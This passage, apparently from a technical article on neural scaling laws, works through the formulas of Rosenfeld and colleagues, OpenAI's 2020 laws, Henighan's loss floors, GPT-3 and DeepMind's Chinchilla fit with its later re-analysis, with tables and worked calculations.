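For 75,000 ImageNet images, a sixteenth of the full set, the data term is 16^0.75 = 8. If T is 10, the paper's example value, the network term should be 8/10 = 0.8. The fitted value of a_N is 0.76, and solving 0.76 × N^(-0.61) = 0.8 gives N = 0.92, which is 92% of the size of ResNet-50, or about 23 million parameters.

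To see whether that is a sensible place to stop, put these values into the full formula, with the fitted constants of 3.63 for the floor inside the sum and 18.5 for h:

| Network | Images | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million parameters | 75,000 | 55.7% |
| 94 million parameters | 75,000 | 54.3% |
| Unlimited | 75,000 | 53.2% |
| 23 million parameters | 150,000 | 44.4% |

Quadrupling the size of the network would lower the error by 1.4 points, and no increase in size could lower it by more than 2.5. Doubling the number of pictures would lower it by 11 points. Both changes require more compute, but with these constants, adding pictures is clearly the better choice if someone can get them.

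With all 1.2 million images, the same rule gives a network 28 times the size of ResNet-50, or about 710 million parameters. The team trained no network near that size on ImageNet, so this number is a long extrapolation. It also depends on the choice of T, which is subjective. With T at 5 instead of 10, N_max would be about a third as large.

In this formula, the useful network size grows as D to the power 0.75/0.61 = 1.23, faster than the data. Baidu's exponent of 0.57 for ResNets describes the size with the lowest validation error, so the two exponents are not comparable. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula has no such size, because they required that the error never rise with N. It only has a point where further growth stops being worthwhile. The formula therefore cannot reproduce the slight rise in error for the largest networks on UCF101.

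The calculation also works in reverse, to find how much data a network of limited size can use. The paper then states the condition that N and D must meet to reach a given error with the least compute, a problem DeepMind took up in its Chinchilla work.

### Do data and model size act independently?

Because the coefficients and exponents are treated as constants, doubling the data in the plain sum lowers the error by the same amount for a small network as for a large one. Many later studies of language models used the sum without the envelope, and researchers have since tested this property on much larger sets of runs.

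*Skaling* estimated from 404 language-model runs how the benefit of extra data changes with N. The sum implies no change at all, but the measured benefit was larger for larger models almost everywhere. The sum was accurate for balanced runs and went wrong by several percent where a small model had a great deal of data or a large one had very little. The proposed correction is to raise the two terms together to a power k before adding the floor:

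loss = (a_D D^(-b_D) + a_N N^(-b_N))^k + floor.

With k = 1 this is the original sum. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. On a second grid of 134 runs, the correction reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for three runs well beyond the grid.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They fitted both versions to models with up to about a billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 1.7 billion. Their k was 0.41, and the correction cut the root-mean-square error from 0.0174 to 0.0056. But for models trained on code, and for DeepMind's original Chinchilla measurements, *Skaling* found values of k between 0.77 and 0.90 and hardly any improvement in the predictions.

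More flexible formulas can be more accurate still, but extra constants do not guarantee it. Caballero and colleagues' formula, which allows several bends, extrapolated better than the plain sum on all eight sets of language-model results they compared. For the loss on DeepMind's runs, its typical error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the sum. Another formula, Farseer, has nine constants and restores some of the freedom that Rosenfeld and colleagues gave up by letting the data coefficient and exponent vary with N. In *Skaling*'s tests, it was often less accurate than the plain sum when fitted on the full grids, possibly because it is hard to fit.

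None of these comparisons included the full 2019 formula, which is not purely additive because of its envelope. Near the guessing level, the envelope flattens the error, so a given reduction in the data term lowers the error more when the network term is already small. Extra data therefore helps a larger network more, which is the direction of the effect that *Skaling* measured. This interaction fades as s becomes small compared with h, but it had not faded in the full WikiText-103 run, where s is 10.4 and h is 16.3. The envelope, which the team added for convenience, may therefore have hidden a weakness of the sum, at least for text.

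### Fixed settings and small networks

Rosenfeld and colleagues considered their fixed training settings "both a blessing and a challenge". With nothing to tune, the small runs and the scaling policy specify the large run completely. But the best settings change with scale, as *(Mis)Fitting* also points out. Ajroldi and colleagues tuned learning rate and batch size together and found that the best learning rate fell as N^(-0.42) and rose slightly with D, while the best batch size grew as N^0.15 × D^0.46.

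By those figures, a model with 16 times the parameters and 8 times the data does best with a learning rate about 0.4 times as high and batches about four times as large. The exponents come from transformers, differ considerably between studies and may not hold for ResNets. Still, they suggest that a single learning rate and batch size are unlikely to suit both the smallest and largest setups in the ImageNet experiment.

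The 2019 formula therefore predicts the error of a large network trained with the old settings, and a tuned one may do better. If poor tuning adds error that changes with size, the fitted exponents also reflect it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjectured that the same formula would still hold if the settings followed a policy of their own, as the width does, but they left this to future work. The runs in *Skaling*'s own grid follow such a policy, taking the learning rate and batch size from a published formula in N and D. The plain sum still missed the largest models in these runs by 5.2%, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation for its errors.

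The networks were also small, even for the time. The largest text model had 41 million parameters and was trained on 100 million words, and the experiments could not show whether the pattern would continue for models hundreds of times larger. Rosenfeld writes in his thesis that OpenAI's 2020 study of language models reached very similar results and corroborated them at a much larger scale. The study did support the general idea that one function of N and D can predict the loss, but its formula is different. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's formula cannot be rewritten as a sum of separate terms, because the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model.

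## OpenAI's 2020 power laws for language models

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, far more than any of Rosenfeld and colleagues' networks had. The laws covered about six orders of magnitude in model size (N), more than two in dataset size (D) and eight in compute (C). GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the study.

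### The training runs

The models were mostly transformers that read text from left to right, up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and predicted each next token. The training text, WebText2, contained about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The smallest model had 768 parameters, and the smallest dataset had 22 million tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates with about 524,000 tokens in each batch, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the full dataset.

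N leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. When the team included them, models with different numbers of layers followed different curves, whereas nearly all the models followed a single curve when they were left out. The team also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. Loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell with N at almost the same rate.

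### Three laws, each for a different bottleneck

Kaplan and colleagues wrote each law as

loss = (X_c / X)^b.

This is the usual power law with a = X_c^b and no floor. X_c is the scale at which the loss would reach 1 nat if the trend continued that far. Its value depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The last two columns of the table are calculated from b.

| Resource | X_c | b | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
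|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 8.8 × 10^13 | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Data, D | 5.4 × 10^13 tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C | 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days | 0.050 | 11% | about a million times |

(A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, a day's work at 10^15 operations per second.)

Each law applies only when the other resources are plentiful, so ten times the data will not lower the loss by 20% if the model is too small to use it. For the size law, the team trained models almost to convergence on the full dataset. For the data law, they trained one network with about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. With 22 billion tokens, the data law gives a loss of 2.10 nats, but the size law gives 2.44 for a network of that size, so the data law no longer holds because the network's size limits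 the loss.

The compute law includes a correction for batch size. Nearly all the runs used the same batch size, which wastes compute while the loss is still high, because a much smaller batch would give almost as good an update. By the paper's formula, a run that stopped at 6 nats could have reached that loss with a fourteenth of the compute, and one that stopped at 3 nats with about two thirds. The correction is largest for the runs that used the least compute, so it flattens the line and lowers b from 0.057 to 0.050.

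### One formula for model size and data

To predict the loss when N and D both matter, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

loss = [(N_c / N)^(b_N/b_D) + D_c / D]^(b_D).

They chose this form to meet three requirements. First, a change of tokenizer should only multiply the loss by a constant. Second, the formula should reduce to the size law when data is unlimited and to the data law when the model is unlimited. The third requirement, which was more speculative, was that for a fixed model and a very large dataset, the penalty for limited data should shrink as 1/D, because the variance due to a finite sample shrinks that way. The team wrote that they would not be very confident in this argument without measurements to confirm it.

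Fitting both variables together gave b_N = 0.076, b_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, close to the values from the separate laws. The formula matched the measurements well except on the smallest dataset, where a full pass through the text took only 40 updates.

These constants give the following losses, in nats:

| Model | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
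| 10 million parameters | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.79 | 2.42 | 2.32 |

The formula measures overfitting as the gap between a model's loss and the loss it would reach with unlimited data. With a billion tokens, the gap is 1.6% for the small model and about 20% for the large one, which has far more capacity to memorise chance details of its training text. Even so, the larger model always has the lower loss, because the formula assumes training stops before the test loss starts to rise.

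The relative size of the gap depends only on N^0.74 / D, so a model with 8 times the parameters needs about 5 times the data to keep the gap constant. To hold it to about 2%, roughly the variation between runs with different random seeds, D has to be at least 5,000 × N^0.74. For a billion parameters that is 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2. In Baidu's word models, by contrast, data had to grow faster than the best model size. But Baidu had removed regularisation, while OpenAI used a fixed amount of it and stopped runs early, so the two results describe different procedures.

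The formula differs from Rosenfeld and colleagues' sum,

error = a_D D^(-b_D) + a_N N^(-b_N) + floor,

in every part:

- **Model term.** In the sum, this is a complete power law that adds its own share of the error. In OpenAI's formula it has the exponent b_N/b_D, about 0.74, and becomes a loss only through the outer power.
- **Data term.** The sum has D^(-b_D) for every model. OpenAI's formula has 1/D inside the bracket, so for a fixed model the data penalty eventually shrinks as 1/D, which is much faster.
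- **Outer power.** The sum has none, so ten times the data lowers the error by the same amount at any N. In the table above, it lowers the loss by 0.05 nats for the small model and 0.37 for the large one.
- **Floor.** The sum has one and OpenAI's formula does not, which leaves four constants to fit instead of five.

In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues considered a more symmetrical version, with a free exponent on each term and another on the bracket. They rejected it because it needed an extra constant and did not meet the 1/D requirement. The formula in *Skaling* has the same form with a floor added, and it predicted large models better than the plain sum on some sets of runs.

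### Why the laws had no floor

Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off eventually, but they saw no bend at the upper end of any of the three trends and concluded that the floor must be far below the losses they had reached. Including a floor in the laws would have added a constant that the measurements could do little to determine. Within the measured range, the laws fitted well without one, and much better than alternatives such as a logarithm.

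The team's equations also implied that the trends must break down. The team had found that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, a conclusion that DeepMind's Chinchilla study later overturned. Training data would then grow only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. The data law sets a lower limit on the loss, and this limit would fall more slowly than the loss predicted by the compute law, so the predicted loss would eventually drop below the limit.

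With the paper's rounded constants, the compute law predicts a loss of 2.66 nats at 1 petaflop-day, above the data law's lower limit of 1.98. At a million petaflop-days, it predicts 1.33, which is below the limit of 1.41, so at least one of the laws must have failed by then. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that the scales could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded constants put the crossing nearer 10^5 petaflop-days and 1.5 nats, because its location is very sensitive to the second digit of an exponent.

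They conjectured that the crossing marks the point where a transformer has learned all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of language. This is hard to reconcile with the straight lines. If the loss had a floor of 1.7 and the amount above it followed a single power law, the slope on log-log axes would be 40% smaller at a loss of 3 than at a loss of 6, and the team saw no such bend.

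The crossing also depends heavily on the recommended model size. If data grew as C^0.5, roughly as DeepMind later recommended, the data law's limit would fall as C^(-0.0475), almost as fast as the compute law, and the two lines would hardly converge. The conflict is therefore good evidence of an error in the 2020 laws, but weak evidence about the entropy of language.

Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found the same conflict in models of small images but suggested a different explanation. Larger models learn more from each token, so their training curves move closer to the data law. Eventually the compute law would bend to follow the data law, and the best balance between model size and data might change too.

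### Floors for images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on other data. They turned each kind into a sequence of tokens: the colour values of about 100 million web images, compressed video frames, images paired with captions, and the characters of computer-generated mathematics problems. On log-log axes, many of these curves clearly flattened, so the team added a floor:

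loss = floor + (X_c / X)^b.

The table gives some of the results, in nats per token.

| Data | Floor, varying N | b for N | Floor, varying C | b for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 0.24 | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Images generated from captions | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
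| Language | none | 0.070 | none | 0.048 |

The exponents for language are not comparable with the others, because they describe the whole loss and not just the excess.

### The floor as entropy

The reading of the floor as the data's entropy rests on an identity in information theory. For any model,

cross-entropy loss = entropy of the data + Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose the next token is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Its average loss is 0.592 nats. A model with the correct probabilities would still have an average loss of 0.500 nats, the entropy, because the outcome is uncertain. The remaining 0.092 nats, the divergence, comes from the model's wrong probabilities and is the only part that training can remove.

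The identity is exact, but a fitted floor equals the entropy only if the divergence goes to zero as scale grows. Henighan and colleagues assumed that it would if the data became unlimited first, and then the model and the compute. They trusted the floors from the compute fits more than those from the size fits, because their largest models had not fully converged.

For 8 × 8 images, the team estimated a floor of 599 nats per image by varying D and 602 by varying C. For 16 × 16 images, the estimates were 2,013 and 2,023. This close agreement is some evidence that the floors do not reflect the limits of a particular model or dataset, although a weakness shared by all transformers could still raise both estimates by the same amount.

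Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the entropy is zero, yet the fitted floors are 0.28 and 0.14. These floors were measured on problems harder than the training problems, and even a perfect model of the training data may do badly on different data. A positive floor therefore does not refute the interpretation of the floor as entropy, but a floor measured on unfamiliar data combines entropy with the mismatch between the two kinds of data. The two estimates also differ by a factor of two, possibly because of weight decay, a regularisation setting that affected the compute fit.

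If the excess loss is the divergence, it measures how much a model has left to learn, even when the total loss has almost stopped falling. By the size law, a model with a billion parameters is only about 4 nats per image above the floor for 8 × 8 images, out of a total loss of about 600. Getting within 1 nat would take about 1,900 petaflop-days of compute. For 32 × 32 images, the same formula gives 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days, so adding compute in this way is far from a practical means of modeling even these tiny images near-perfectly.

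Even GPT-3's losses gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives theoretical support for the same interpretation. It splits the loss according to how many earlier tokens the model can use. If training succeeds, the loss for each length of context approaches the uncertainty that remains after reading that much text. More context never increases this uncertainty, so a floor on the loss for language would also depend on how much text the model reads at once.

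### GPT-3 and the curve

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3 to test how far the language trend would go. They wanted a model that could do a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its input, without further training, which earlier models did poorly. They reasoned that since loss improves smoothly with scale and correlates with performance on many tasks, this ability might improve with scale too.

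The scaling laws also influenced the design of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual, citing the 2020 analysis as the reason. Since a network's shape had little effect on its loss, they chose depths and widths to suit their hardware. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Henighan and colleagues wrote that the laws "partially motivated" the work.

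The team trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens as the largest model, and plotted loss against compute for all eight. The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days of compute (by C ≈ 6ND), for which Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, with its published constants, gives a loss of 1.76 nats. A later curve based on the GPT-3 models' own results gives 1.73, a difference of about 2%. GPT-3 had slightly different training text and a context window twice as long as the models used to fit the law, which Henighan and colleagues estimated could change the loss by up to about 2%. The law therefore held about as well as anyone could check. Kaplan and colleagues published it before the GPT-3 paper appeared, but they had not forecast a loss for this run.

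The compute law is the right one for this comparison. The size law predicts a loss of 1.60 nats for 175 billion parameters, but it applies to models trained to convergence, and GPT-3's training stopped well short of that.

The power law in N seemed to hold less well for DeepMind's next large model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that loss plotted against model size on log-log axes was nearly a straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher's loss was noticeably off that line. The gap was large on a set of news summaries and absent on a collection of books. DeepMind's researchers concluded that either Gopher had trained for too short a time or the power law was bending at that scale.

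### What later work corrected and what it kept

The OpenAI team's advice to put most extra compute into parameters did not last. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the advice to how the team counted compute and tuned small models.

Leaving out embeddings also distorted the exponents. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies this choice, together with the small size of many of the models, as the main source of bias. Size matters because embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models. In the study by Kaplan and colleagues, a model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them. One with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has 1.47 billion without and 1.56 billion with them. From the smaller model to the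 larger, N grows 3,750-fold if embeddings are excluded but only 224-fold if they are included. The same fall in loss that gives an exponent of 0.076 without embeddings therefore gives an average of about 0.12 with them.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* recommends counting all parameters and including a floor when fitting loss against compute. Many researchers now include a floor, but some still use the plain power law for comparisons over a limited range. For example, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of generating text, fits the lowest loss at each compute budget with a straight line on log-log axes and no floor.

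## DeepMind's Chinchilla forecast and the dispute over its fit

By early 2022, developers were using most of their extra compute to add parameters, as OpenAI's 2020 laws advised. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was the best use of compute. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They forecast that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would beat Gopher for the same compute. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it did beat Gopher. Two years later, another team found that one of the three fits behind the forecast was wrong.

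### Three estimates of the best split

The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. No run used up the available text, so the loss on each new batch was a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. In every run, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve, which the team made as long as the run itself. Losses were noticeably worse when the curve was more than 25% longer than the run.

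The team first trained each model size for four different lengths and plotted loss against compute for all the runs. At 1,500 levels of compute, they found which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had seen, then fitted power laws to those sizes and token counts.

They also fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained a range of model sizes at each, with more tokens for the smaller models. Plotted against log N, the losses at each budget form a valley, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine best sizes.

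Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses from both sets of runs and calculated the best split from it.

If the best N grows as C^p, the best D grows as C^(1−p), because compute is proportional to N × D. The table gives the estimates of p, with 80% intervals from repeating each analysis on random subsets of the data.

| Method | p | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training curve | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
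| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | |

With p = 0.5, ten times the compute trains a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as many tokens. With OpenAI's value of 0.73, the model is 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget method on other text and found p = 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

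### The formula and how the team fitted it

The formula is Rosenfeld and colleagues' sum without the envelope:

loss = floor + a_N N^(-b_N) + a_D D^(-b_D).

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They interpreted the floor, E, as the entropy of natural text. The model term, A/N^α, is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from stopping after a limited number of updates on a limited amount of text. Theory for simpler systems suggested exponents of about 0.5 for both terms.

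To find the five constants, the team compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. If r is the difference for one run, its penalty is

r²/2 when |r| is at most 0.001, and

0.001 × (|r| − 0.0005) when |r| is larger.

This is the Huber loss, which limits the influence of unusual runs. A difference of 0.1, or about 10%, costs roughly ten times as much as a difference of 0.01, whereas under ordinary least squares it would cost a hundred times as much. A search program adjusted the constants to reduce the total penalty, starting from 4,500 different combinations in case it got stuck in a poor local solution. The published result was

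loss = 1.69 + 406.4 N^(-0.34) + 410.7 D^(-0.28).

### Deriving the best split

Suppose N rises by 1% and D falls by 1%, so that C = 6ND stays the same. The model term falls by about b_N per cent and the data term rises by about b_D per cent. The loss is at its lowest when these two changes cancel:

b_N × a_N N^(-b_N) = b_D × a_D D^(-b_D).

Replacing D with C/(6N) and collecting the powers of N gives

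best N = G × (C/6)^(b_D/(b_N + b_D)),

best D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(b_N/(b_N + b_D)),

where G = (b_N a_N / (b_D a_D))^(1/(b_N + b_D)).

The growth exponent p is therefore b_D/(b_N + b_D). The floor does not affect p because it is the same for every split. With a larger b_D, the data term shrinks faster as tokens are added, so less of the extra compute needs to go into data. The published exponents give p = 0.28/0.62 = 0.45. The paper reports 0.46 because the team used unrounded values.

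### Gopher against Chinchilla

The published constants give these predictions, in nats per token:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Model term | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data term | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's model term was already small, so most of its excess loss came from too little data. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters, which adds 0.03 nats to the predicted loss, but its extra tokens remove 0.09. By the 6ND estimate, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, although DeepMind treated the budgets as equal. The difference hardly matters here, because spending that extra compute on more tokens for a model of Gopher's size would have lowered its predicted loss by only 0.01.

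For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, DeepMind estimated an optimal model size of 67 billion parameters from the training curves and 40 billion from the fitted formula. It chose 70 billion, at the top of the range, for data and computing efficiency.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost everything the team measured. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and was worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench test collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a public collection of documents. The loss fell from 0.691 to 0.667 bits per byte on web pages and from 0.656 to 0.548 on old books. The team put less weight on these text results because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much data and so was more likely to have seen some of the test text.

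The comparison does not isolate the split between parameters and data, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a more precise copy of its parameters during training and a slightly different tokenizer. In a test with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from them. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment at 10^21 operations, DeepMind trained a model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size its own analysis implied, and one with 4.74 billion, close to the size it derived from OpenAI's analysis. Both models had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

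### Why OpenAI's advice was different

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate schedule. OpenAI had used a schedule lasting about 130 billion tokens for all its models, so a model measured after 10 billion tokens still had a learning rate near its peak and a higher loss than if the schedule had ended there. DeepMind believed these inflated losses had made data seem less valuable relative to parameters.

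This turned out to be a minor cause. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result and then made one correction after another, in over 900 runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text:

| Setup, with each correction added in turn | p | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
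| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The sequence starts above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw estimate was 0.88. Its correction for batch size brought that down to 0.73.

The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which raises p. For example, suppose the best N and the best D both grow 100-fold. Compute then grows 10,000-fold, and p is 0.5. If the omission makes N appear to grow 1,000-fold, compute appears to grow 100,000-fold, and p becomes 3/5, or 0.6.

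During warm-up, the learning rate rises gradually from zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of the whole run for many small models. Those models had to train longer than was ideal to complete it. At larger budgets, where the warm-up no longer mattered, the best number of tokens grew slowly, so it appeared that most of the extra compute should go into adding parameters. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to N.

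Porian and colleagues' last correction was to tune the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. With OpenAI's batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few. For Chinchilla's compute, the corrected law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, even though the learning rate never decayed.

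A learning-rate schedule can be good enough for choosing the split between model size and data but still lead to a poor forecast of the loss. In Porian and colleagues' runs, decaying the learning rate lowered the loss substantially at every scale, and Lourie and colleagues found that it cut the squared error of their extrapolated losses by 98%.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Pearce and Song, offers a simpler explanation. They rewrote DeepMind's formula in terms of parameters without embeddings and simulated training runs over OpenAI's range of model sizes. The resulting relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law, but fitting one over that range gives p = 0.74, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. They also trained five tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters, and found p = 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out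 the embeddings.

The same change brings the two teams' loss curves closer together. In DeepMind's formula, the excess loss at the best split of compute between model size and data falls as C^(-0.155). When Pearce and Song left out the embeddings and fitted a law without a floor on the loss, the exponent became -0.066, near OpenAI's uncorrected -0.057.

In both explanations, counting matters and the decay schedule has little effect, but Pearce and Song did not examine warm-up. Porian and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the size of each effect because they used much larger training runs. They also reproduced OpenAI's corrected exponent, with p = 0.717, by combining well-tuned settings with the old counting and the long warm-up. All of these problems fade as models grow, so OpenAI's small runs had a bias that its largest models did not share, and extrapolating from them biased the predictions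 for larger models.

### The replication

The fitted formula, one of DeepMind's three methods, implied smaller models than the other two, and its interval for p was only 0.001 wide. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, tried to repeat that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the measurements from a figure in the DeepMind paper, where each dot's position showed a run's model size and compute and its colour showed the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

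They recovered 245 runs and set aside five that had unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the same formula with the same penalty. The table compares the constants, with the standard errors of the new ones in brackets. The unrounded original constants come from comments DeepMind left in the source file of its paper.

| Constant | Published | Unrounded | Re-fit |
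|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| a_N | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| b_N | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| a_D | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| b_D | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The published formula's predictions differed systematically from the recovered losses, and most of that misfit came from rounding. Because D is so large, rounding the exponent b_D from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even with the unrounded constants, the original formula fitted significantly worse than the new one.

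DeepMind's narrow interval also suggested a problem with its fit. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval for p was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 runs.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, confirmed the error and explained its cause. The team had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. This does not change which constants are best, but it made the value being minimized so small that the search program stopped before reaching them. The repeated fits used to estimate the uncertainty also stopped early. Their constants barely moved from their starting values, so the fits agreed with one another far too well.

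### How the new exponents change the split

The three sets of constants give the following splits for Gopher's budget and for a much larger one:

| Constants | p | Best split at 5.76 × 10^23 operations | Tokens per parameter | Best split at 10^26 operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.45 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 93 | 330 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 153 |
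| Unrounded | 0.46 | 40 billion, 2.4 trillion | 59 | 424 billion, 39 trillion | 93 |
| Re-fit | 0.51 | 72 billion, 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.0 trillion, 16 trillion | 16 |

The re-fit gives almost exactly Chinchilla's size and agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. It also removes the steady rise in tokens per parameter with compute, which occurs when p is below 0.5 because data has to grow faster than the model. At p = 0.51 the ratio hardly changes, which supports the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is still uncertain at large scale, since Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit at 10^26 operations.

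DeepMind had two other estimates and chose a size for Chinchilla close to theirs, so the model's success was not evidence for the published constants. The re-fit formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. It still favors Chinchilla, but the predicted gain is only about half as large as with the published constants.

Even a 40-billion-parameter model, the size implied by the faulty fit, would probably have beaten Gopher, because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. By the re-fit formula, a model of that size trained with Gopher's compute budget would have a loss only 0.003 nats above the lowest possible for that budget. A run with the best split between parameters and data could have reached the same loss with about 11% less compute. For a model of Gopher's size, 280 billion parameters, the saving would have been about 47%. The test could show that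 Gopher was far too large, but could not distinguish between formulas that both placed the optimum well below Gopher's size.

Using the wrong constants matters more at larger compute budgets. At 10^26 operations, following the unrounded original constants would waste about 23% of the compute if the re-fit is right. The loss forecasts also conflict, because the original constants give a lowest loss of 1.79 at that budget, while the re-fit puts the lowest possible loss at any budget at 1.82.

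### Later re-analyses

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula to recalculate the parameter count N of each of DeepMind's 50 models from its listed dimensions. Their counts differed from DeepMind's by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. Refitting with the recalculated counts barely changed the constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. A roughly constant percentage error does little harm because multiplying every N by the same factor changes a_N but not b_N.

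Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters is more damaging, because the change is proportionally large for a small model and negligible for a large one. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters, b_N ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With b_D at 0.366, p would fall from 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. Subtracting parameters raises p, as leaving out the embeddings did in OpenAI's study.

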